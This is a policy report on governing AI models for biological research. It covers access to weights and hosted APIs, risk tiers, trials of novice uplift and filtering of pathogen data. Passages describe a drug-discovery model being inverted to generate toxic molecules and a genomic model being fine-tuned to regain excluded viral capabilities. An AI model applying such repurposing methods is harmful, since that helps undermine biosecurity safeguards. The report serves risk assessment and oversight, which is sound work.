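# Governing High-Risk AI Models in Sensitive Scientific Research: Access, Repurposing and Ethics Review

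## Scientific AI models and the bodies that oversee research

A scientific AI model is one that its developers trained or adapted for research, such as predicting the structure of a protein, designing a molecule or planning an experiment. Most of these models present little danger, and many are useful in medicine. A few have what biosecurity specialists call misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning that they could materially help someone who wanted to cause harm. Others lack those capabilities but are used for tasks their developers never tested them on. Governing these models means deciding who may use them and for what, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. These decisions are split among developers, funders, journals, government agencies and several kinds of committee, most of which took shape before the models existed.

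### Specialised tools and general-purpose models

Access rules and their vocabulary are most developed in biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines a biological AI tool as one trained on biological data to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain's sequence, a task that used to take a biochemist months of laboratory work. It does nothing else, so it cannot explain a laboratory protocol or summarise a paper.

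A general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, is trained on text and code of every sort, and science is one of many things it is good at. Such models can now do some of the biological work that was left to specialised tools a few years ago. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its GPT-6 models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Proteins that bind to a chosen target are a common starting point for drugs. Some models fall between the general-purpose and specialised categories, such as GPT-Rosalind, a GPT model that OpenAI tuned for scientific work, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

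*Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a finer classification, listing five kinds of AI system with dual-use applications in biology: large language models; biological foundation models, which researchers can adapt to many biological tasks; biological design tools, which do one task or a few; AI science agents, which plan and carry out research steps; and autonomous laboratories, where AI directs robots that run the experiments. The last two are mostly combinations of the others with extra software or hardware, so for many purposes the simpler division into specialised and general-purpose is enough.

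That division matters for governance partly because specialised tools take skill to use. The user often has to choose the right tool, prepare the inputs, work from a command line, write scripts and interpret technical output, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. This difficulty has acted as an unintended safeguard, but general-purpose models are weakening it by doing those steps for the user.

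The two types also differ in what a safeguard can act on. A developer can train a general-purpose model to decline a dangerous request because the request is written in words. A protein model receives a string of letters, usually with no stated purpose to object to, and returns numbers or another string. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) likewise argue in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that alignment techniques for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. The safety of specialised tools therefore depends more on who can access them.

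### Code, data, weights and hosted access

Access to a model can mean access to its code, its training data or its weights. The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms. The training data are the examples it learned from. The weights are the numbers it learned, and together with the code they make up the finished model. Carter and Butchello explain what each part allows a recipient to do. Code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge whether the method is new. Code plus data lets a competent user with enough computing power train an equivalent model. Anyone with the code and the weights can run the model, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, all without supervision. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer cannot recall it after release. With hosted access, the operator instead keeps the weights on its own servers and users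 send queries through an interface (an API), so the operator can monitor what users do and cut them off.

Specialised tools are usually small, because a narrow task needs fewer weights and many of their builders are academics with modest computing budgets. There are exceptions, such as the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM, which the Belfer Center reports has 100 billion parameters. But a typical tool runs on equipment that a university laboratory already owns, so its makers have little practical reason to host it for others, and hosting costs money. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) that independent academics and small startups cannot afford to build managed access, in which only users who meet stated criteria get the model.

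Scientific custom also favors openness. Scientists expect to be able to check and reuse each other's work, and for a model that requires the code and the weights. At the same workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 under restricted access, scientific leaders signed an open letter of protest. Within six months, according to the Belfer Center, the company had released the full code and weights. According to Carter and Butchello, however, the weights go only to users who can show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation, while everyone else gets a version of the model through hosted access.

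Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. The second figure covers only part of a sample of 57, so a few more or fewer open releases would change it. The analysis also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how easy it was to obtain. This is more telling, because some correlation would be expected if developers had been holding back their riskier tools.

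### Dual use and the Fink report

Knowledge and tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term comes from arms control, where it referred to civilian technology with military uses. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) did the most to establish its meaning in biology. It is usually called the Fink report, after committee chair Gerald Fink. Working in the aftermath of the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, the committee found that existing guidelines might well protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidents, but that no national or international review body had the authority to assess beforehand whether a proposed experiment's potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

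To fill that gap, the committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including work that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or help it escape detection. Institutional biosafety committees already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 US institutions, by the National Research Council's count. The committee recommended that they review proposals for these experiments first and refer difficult ones to a national panel. It left decisions about publication to scientists and journals, and asked for a national advisory board, which the US government later created.

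Specialists distinguish biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised harm. The Fink committee in effect asked bodies built for biosafety to take on biosecurity as well.

American policy has changed several times since. The current version, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued on 20 July 2026 and replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is roughly work that could make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways, with serious consequences for society. The list looks much like the one from 2004. Microbiologists have objected that the policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's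 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The passage most relevant to AI applies the policy to proposals that include plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of computer-based research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even where the software may design novel biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments.

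Drawing the line there is defensible. A design alone cannot infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to know whether it worked. But by the time someone proposes to build something, the model that designed it may have been on a public website for years, and a person with bad intentions is unlikely to submit a proposal.

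### What each body can stop

Six kinds of body recur in any account of how research models reach the world.

| Body | What it can stop | What it usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The release of weights, or a given user's hosted access | Use of weights that people have already downloaded |
| Funders | A project that depends on their money | Work that someone else pays for |
| Journals | Publication of a paper in their own pages | Preprints, and weights posted elsewhere |
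| Biosafety committees | Laboratory work with hazardous biological material at their own institution | Work done wholly on a computer |
| Research ethics committees | A study that involves human participants | Most of what others later do with the results |
| Regulators | Conduct that a law or binding rule covers | Models that no such rule covers |

Developers have the most direct control, and some use it. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM3 before release. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that the model stayed useful overall but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, which vaccine researchers care about. Some developers also run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted organisations capabilities that are not available to the public.

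Funders can act earliest. Some have signed the Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, which encourages biosecurity review before they release any money. Under the 2026 policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function work could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

Journal review often comes too late to affect a model's release. Gitter observed that developers can post weights at any stage, and that some skip journals entirely. When prepublication review does happen, its outcome can depend on who the reviewers are. James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience said that when a sensitive paper his company wrote with Microsoft was reviewed, the reviewers' opinions tracked their own tolerance for risk. He warned that the most cautious reviewers can have outsized influence, with information being removed from a paper until everyone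 is satisfied.

A biosafety committee looks at hazardous materials in the laboratory, while a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) looks at how a study may affect its participants. The NIH, the main US public funder of biomedical research, calls these committees and those for animal research the three "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight in its *Request for Comment* (2026). None of the three kinds of committee focuses on AI models.

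Regulators can enforce rules only where a law gives them the power to do so. The Congressional Research Service finds no single US federal statute on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins. It also finds no federal legislation giving broad powers over AI. A White House policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy places duties on those suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI design models.

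### One model, three questions

Gaps between these bodies raise three questions: who decides on access to a model, who is accountable when the model is put to a new use, and whether ethics bodies can cover what the others miss. A hypothetical case shows how these questions arise.

Suppose a university laboratory trains a small model called Sorrel on public sequence data and on blood samples from 600 volunteers, most of them students and staff. Sorrel takes the genetic sequence of a new variant of a respiratory virus and predicts how well antibodies from earlier infection or vaccination will still recognise the variant. The laboratory wants to use it to help choose the strains for next year's vaccine. The same predictions might also be useful to someone who wanted a virus that evades vaccines.

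A doctoral student and a supervisor put their model's weights on a public repository so that other groups can check their results. No oversight body has reviewed the release. The funder approved the grant three years ago, when the application didn't mention releasing a model. The project involves no live virus for the biosafety committee to review. The research ethics committee approved the taking of blood and checked the consent forms, and the journal won't see the manuscript until spring. The student and supervisor may not have realized that by posting the weights they were deciding to give everyone permanent access to the model.

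A year later a company downloads Sorrel, trains it further on clinic records and sells it to hospitals as a score of how well protected each patient is. This is repurposing, which means using a model for a task, population or setting other than the one it was built and tested for. Sorrel made predictions about viruses. The laboratory never tested it for predictions about people, and its licence disclaims all liability. The company cites the laboratory's published accuracy figures, which are for a different task. It also markets the score as a planning aid, hoping that the medical-device regulator won't intervene. If the score is wrong about a patient, each party has a reason to think that someone else is responsible.

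Then a regional health agency buys the product to decide which districts get mobile vaccination clinics first. Few of the original volunteers were over sixty, and the clinic records did not make up for it. The score therefore overestimates how well protected older people are, so districts with many pensioners rank lower and wait longer. This is a downstream harm, because it falls on people who were never in the study rather than on the volunteers. The ethics committee that approved the study closed its file when the last volunteer finished. The agency's own ethics committee reviews only research, and the agency regards running mobile clinics as a service.

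## What counts as a high-risk scientific model

Nobody stopped the release of Sorrel's weights. Whether anybody should have depends on how dangerous the model was, which is hard to settle because "high risk" can refer to what a model can do, how likely someone is to misuse it, or how bad the result would be.

Misuse-relevant capabilities are properties of a model, but the likelihood that someone could use them to cause harm depends mostly on things outside it, such as that person's skill, equipment and materials, and whether they could have managed without the model. The size of the harm depends on what they end up with. For example, a virus that spreads can reach people on other continents, whereas a poison harms only the people exposed to it.

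A scientific model is high risk, then, if it has a misuse-relevant capability, if access to it would appreciably raise the chance that someone causes harm, and if that harm would be severe. As a rough formula:

added risk = (chance of harm with the model − chance of harm without it) × size of the harm

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and a proper assessment would have to add up many kinds of harm and attacker. The formula still helps explain how an impressive model can add little risk. If an attacker would do just as well with ordinary software, the difference in brackets is close to zero, however well the model performs in tests.

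This definition draws on several sources. Carter and Butchello make the risk of misuse depend on a tool's capabilities and on the likelihood that someone would successfully use it to cause harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues add the size of the harm, arguing that evaluators should prioritize capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. A 2018 National Academies framework adds the potential for mitigation, which would reduce the size of the harm in the formula, since the same virus does less damage to a population that has a vaccine.

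The likelihood of harm from a model can change even if the model does not. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents built on language models can carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. A protein model may therefore pose more risk today than it did in 2023.

### The four risk levels

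Estimating likelihood properly takes knowledge of how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and who might start one. Most developers don't have that knowledge, so Carter and Butchello propose a simpler scheme that relies mainly on capability.

| Risk level | Misuse-relevant capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
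| 2 | Low | A foundation model that learned from large, diverse sets of protein or genome sequences and works across many domains of life, but that nobody has validated in experiments |
| 3 | Medium | A model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, that can evade existing immunity |
| 4 | High | A model that learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experimental data on how different variants behave |

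Only level 1 tools would go out in full to everyone, with stricter conditions at each level above.

To assign a tool to a level, a developer first assesses how much it could contribute to any of the misuse scenarios that the framework lists for eight types of tool. The developer then considers three aggravating factors: new experimental data, novel designs and generality. Data are the main bottleneck for pathogen models, so a model trained on measurements nobody else has may do things no other model can. A model that produces working molecules very unlike anything in nature may deserve a higher level, particularly if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work. A model that gives designs or predictions across a wide range of organisms may also deserve a higher level.

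The framework doesn't say how much each factor should count, so two careful developers could easily place the same tool at different levels. Sorrel, for example, predicts how well a virus variant escapes immunity, and its makers trained it on new data they generated from 600 blood samples. But it doesn't design anything, and it covers only one virus. If that virus counts as a high-risk pathogen, Sorrel is close to the level 4 example. Otherwise it is probably at level 3. The student and the supervisor would make this judgement, and they want to publish.

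### How the Global Risk Index scored tools

Outsiders have also tried to rate tools. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026) explains in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, slightly more than the 1,107 that Chan and colleagues cite, and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. It scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the results.

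RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of 57 tools its highest rating, "Red". Several of these had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 required no immediate action. Chan and colleagues describe 61.5% of the Red tools (eight of the 13) as fully open.

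That share needs careful interpretation because availability counts toward the combined score, which makes open tools more likely to reach the top category. The team also chose the 57 tools from among the most advanced in the field, so 13 out of 57 does not imply that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The lack of safeguards is harder to explain away. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes from the University of Virginia, reports that 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards.

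Ratings of this kind also can't rely on direct tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can test a chatbot by trying to extract dangerous help from it. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the equivalent for a design tool would be to design a novel virus and test its virulence, which would be dangerous and costly. It suggests that governments instead regularly survey the published literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. Such surveys will miss anything unpublished and go out of date quickly. RAND is now building an observatory to track tools continuously and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models.

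### Three hard cases

Gene therapy uses the adeno-associated virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some patients already have antibodies against the virus, so a model that designs versions their immune systems don't recognise is medically valuable. Immune evasion is also one of the capabilities that worries biosecurity specialists most, which presumably explains the medium rating. But the gene-therapy versions of this virus cannot replicate, and Carter and Butchello consider their example model unlikely to generalise to other viruses. The model looks overrated given the size of the harm it could cause. The method might carry over to a more dangerous virus even if the model doesn't, but that would take comparable data, and this is one of the few virus families for which such data exist. Level 2 would be defensible until such data are more widely available.

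The broad, unvalidated foundation model raises the opposite worry. Evo 2 is a genomic language model, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life but left out viruses known to infect humans. Before anyone had tested its output in a laboratory, it would have fitted the level 2 description well. Chan and colleagues report that one group later trained the model further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and the altered version had a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus. They also report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 16 of which proved viable.

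Anyone rating Evo 2 today would have to give it a higher risk level than at its release, even though its published weights have not changed. A risk level reflects what people know about a model at the time, and for an open-weight model much of that knowledge arrives after release, when it is too late to act on it. It would be safer to rate a broad model by what a competent group could turn it into with some further training.

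In the best-known case, reported in 2022, Urbina and colleagues took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to favor them. Within hours it had generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known toxic agents and new ones. The case showed that a developer's good purpose does not indicate what a model can do, and people often cite it as proof of extreme danger.

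The model's list of toxic molecules is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem, because the molecules were predictions. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) reports that a useful designed molecule must be possible to make, get past the body's physical barriers and act on the intended target, and that models could not yet satisfy arbitrary combinations of such requirements. A long list of new toxic chemicals also adds less danger than its length suggests because toxic chemicals already exist, and a chemical does not spread from person to person. Whether this model ranks below a mediocre model of a respiratory virus depends on whether the concern is pandemics or poisonings. Calling a model "high risk" requires a threshold of harm, which the four levels don't set.

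### What biological tools can and cannot design

The same National Academies study, from March 2025, is the most thorough official judgement of what specialised tools can do. Its committee concluded that these tools could design simple biomolecules, including toxins, but could not design a self-replicating virus from scratch. Changing an existing pathogen predictably was also difficult, because traits such as virulence depend on many molecular features and on how they interact with the host. There are few good data linking a virus's genetic sequence to such traits, whereas AlphaFold learned from several hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. The committee also thought that better models would not remove the bottleneck of having to build and test any design.

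The committee's reasoning implies that officials should monitor which datasets become available. A public database held more than 15 million sequences of the COVID-19 virus, but researchers had measured how well antibodies recognise only a small fraction of them. The committee therefore recommended that officials start checking for models with a particular capability if the matching kind of dataset appears. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) quotes this "if-then" strategy in full. Sorrel's blood samples are a small example of the missing data.

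Part of this judgement is already out of date. Evo and Evo 2 have generated whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that replicate, which the committee had said existing tools could not do. The conclusion that matters most for security has held up better. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which a new human pathogen designed by AI worked in experiments, and they cite evidence that Evo 2's viable phages stay close to known sequences.

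The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Evo cannot generate viruses that threaten humans, because its developers had left those viruses out of the training data. Brian Hie of Stanford University, one of the researchers, described the omission as extra caution. It is less reassuring for versions that others have trained further than for the model as released. The precaution was voluntary, and Moritz Hanke, a biosecurity researcher, told the newspaper that developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere" on what they should be doing.

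### The trial with novices

Likelihood is the part of the definition with the least evidence, and the largest laboratory experiment on it tested general-purpose models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

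The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four people with language models succeeded (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this fell just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate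 drop in success to more than a doubling.

The models may still help despite this result. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, and they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models also got further before they failed, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet heavier use of the models did not predict success in the cell task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of the difficulty evidently lay in manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

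A real attempt could be harder or easier than the result suggests. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the job easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But the models tested are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The dispute over benchmarks

Given how the models score on tests, one might have expected novices who used them to do much better. One model available to them, OpenAI's o3, outperforms 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to the University of Virginia notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which about 100 experts contributed, finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but that substantial uncertainty remains about how much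 they raise the overall risk.

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed this literature in the preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026). He describes its main subject as the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. In terms of the formula, a benchmark measures capability, which gives only indirect evidence about the chance of harm and none about how much harm there would be.

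Hong and colleagues suggest that the gap arises partly because experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can often recognize a bad answer. The novices in their trial often received wrong genetic sequences and wrong materials from the models, and may not have known what to ask next. Public benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined eight AI companies, found that models had quickly reached the ceiling on the tests the companies most often reported.

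Benchmarks still have some value. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) agrees that many test tasks no longer distinguish between models, but finds recent gains concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risk. If that is right, benchmarks can still show the direction of change, though not the level of danger. Results also depend heavily on the type of task. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models seem to help considerably more with planning and analysis than with work at the laboratory bench.

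Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the sceptics' view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too heavily on the barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn from a teacher. One of their examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome this barrier. But a single success is weak evidence of how often others fail, and this one involved chemistry rather than virology. Their argument is strongest as a warning about whom to study, since would-be attackers may be far more persistent than a paid undergraduate.

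Trials run by developers do not settle whether a model is high-risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports Anthropic's trials with experts, in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written protocols 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold. The company had set a threshold of 2 in advance. Opus 4.5's shortfall of 0.03 is too small to mean much, and outsiders cannot replicate the trials. The developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices used either its own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Kimi users averaged 6.6 points and Beam users 0.4, but one outlier had a large effect. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. A small sample with an outlier is weak evidence for that conclusion or its opposite.

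Even with better trials, there may be no clear line between safe and dangerous models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, contrasts biology with cybersecurity in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. Cybersecurity experts had known for years which milestones would make a model useful for real attacks. Biological capability is harder to observe and measure, and will probably emerge gradually.

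### Accidents

A scientific model can lead to harm that nobody intended. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that assessments of AI and biology have focused largely on deliberate misuse and that accidents deserve more attention. Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI is making advanced biological work possible for more people, who will attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be what Sudarshan and Hersman call "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose intentions are benign or ambiguous and who work at the edge of normal safety rules or outside them.

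Nobody has the numbers needed to decide whether accidents deserve as much attention as misuse. Accidents are frequent and usually limited, while misuse is rare and could be far worse, so either could cause more harm in total. Sudarshan and Hersman describe biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence that still needs specific measures against catastrophic misuse, and they don't propose to trade one for the other.

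The novice trial gives their concern some indirect support. Participants with language models started more tasks and got further into them, but they did not finish the core sequence more often. This did no damage in a supervised laboratory with a harmless virus. Elsewhere, people who can get halfway through a procedure they have not mastered are likely to have accidents.

Sudarshan and Hersman prioritize four measures. Users would need biosafety certification to access the highest-risk models. A central registry would collect incidents and near misses. Insurers, funders and investors would consider safety standards, and automated laboratories would have containment rules for when an experiment must stop. Certification would probably be least effective for hobbyists, since even a level 1 tool, which anyone may download, can lead an inexperienced person to work with live viruses.

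## What access means: data, code, weights and hosted use

A risk level matters only if it changes what people can access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three elements: which part of the model someone receives, what they may do with it, and who they are. These elements allow finer distinctions than the labels "open" and "closed" that developers often use. A developer could let anyone query a model, let a few partner laboratories train it further, and show the code only to reviewers. Kembery and colleagues also warn against placing access on a single scale from closed to open, because a small increase in access does not always bring a small increase in capability. The most important release may be a dataset for a small protein model and the weights for a very large one.

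### What a holder of each part can do

Someone with only the training data can study it directly and use it to train a model of their own design. One developer or funder whom Carter and Butchello interviewed described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. Once people have downloaded a dataset, its owner can't see what they do with it or take it back. If the owner withholds it, other scientists can't check it for errors, combine it with their own data, or find out who is missing from it. Anyone who looked at Sorrel's data, for example, could have seen how few of the volunteers were over sixty.

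Someone who has the code can check the method for mistakes and reuse it on other data, but the code makes no useful predictions until someone trains a model with it. A developer who publishes the code gives up control of the method but keeps control of the trained model if the data stay private or training costs more than most people can afford. If the developer withholds the code, other scientists have to trust the paper's description of the method, which may omit choices that affected the results.

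Weights matter for checking results as well as for using the model. Any laboratory tests the developer reported apply to one particular set of weights, so a group that retrains the model from scratch gets a similar model but cannot confirm the published results exactly. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) announced the release of Evo 2's weights, training code, dataset and the code for running the model. Kembery and colleagues note the paradox that an open release can leave decision-makers knowing less about how people use a model.

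Once a developer has released a model's weights, a licence is its only means of controlling them. Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence for tools at risk level 1. At level 2, the licence would allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it would forbid sharing, preferably in a signed agreement rather than one accepted with a click. Such terms give the developer grounds for complaint if someone passes the model on, but no way of finding out. There are no standard licences for biological tools yet, so each laboratory has to write its own or pay a lawyer to.

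With hosted access, the operator can refuse individual queries or withdraw the model altogether. Other scientists cannot look inside the model, and their work depends on the operator keeping it running. They may still be able to adapt it, since some hosted services let users train the model further on their own data without seeing the weights.

### The NTI rule for matching access to risk

Carter and Butchello combine these differences with their four risk levels in a simple rule.

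| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | Hosted access with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

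When a tool above level 1 is hosted, its users go through the checks for the level below, because a host has more than one chance to catch a problem. A developer who sends out weights checks the recipient once and cannot undo a mistake. A host can grant access after a light check, then monitor the number and pattern of queries, look more closely at heavy users, and screen inputs for anything unusual. If something looks suspicious, the host can contact the user or refuse to return a result.

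This reasoning holds only if the host monitors use. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. A query to a protein model also gives a monitor less information than a chatbot conversation would. A host that offered the lighter checks without monitoring could still shut the tool down but would have little idea when to do so. Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest users. One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, fearing that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

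Hosting can widen access as well as restrict it, because users don't have to run the model themselves. A public health laboratory with no programmer may be unable to use a model's weights but able to use a web page that runs the model. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees cited the Galaxy Hub, a collection of online tools for analysing biological data, as an example. A developer can also offer both forms of access. EvolutionaryScale provides its protein model ESM3 through an API and gives away a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research.

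### Viral data in ESM3-open and Evo 2

A developer can also publish the weights but leave the most worrying data out of training, as the makers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 did with viral data. Evo 2's makers excluded data on all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after these exclusions, ESM3 became noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting fitness (roughly, how well a variant functions) for viruses that infect humans. Evo 2 did no better than chance on certain tasks involving eukaryotic viruses, according to ScienceBlog. Much of the burden fell on legitimate virus researchers, and Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale told the National Academies workshop that the company would keep considering whether to include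 such data in future models.

These results are good evidence that training data shape what a biological model can do, but much weaker evidence about whether a missing ability stays missing once the weights are public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that filtering out viral data weakens a protein model selectively but not durably. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. That justification now looks weak on its own. It would be stronger if the excluded data were hard to obtain, which is the idea behind controlling data at the source.

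### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

After a conference marking fifty years since biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from being used for harm such as biological weapons. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues turned the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what a model could learn from them. A shorter version appeared in *Science* as Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

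| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, usage logs, limits on how much a user can take |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which hosts they infect and whether they can cross to humans | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
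| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion | Approval of each use, secure research environments |
| BDL-4 | The same three traits in variants that exceed known natural strains, for viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening, secure research environments with further identity checks |

The names of the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond. The scheme would cover only new data, and most biological data would stay at BDL-0. The higher levels mainly concern functional data, which link a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped design the scheme, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

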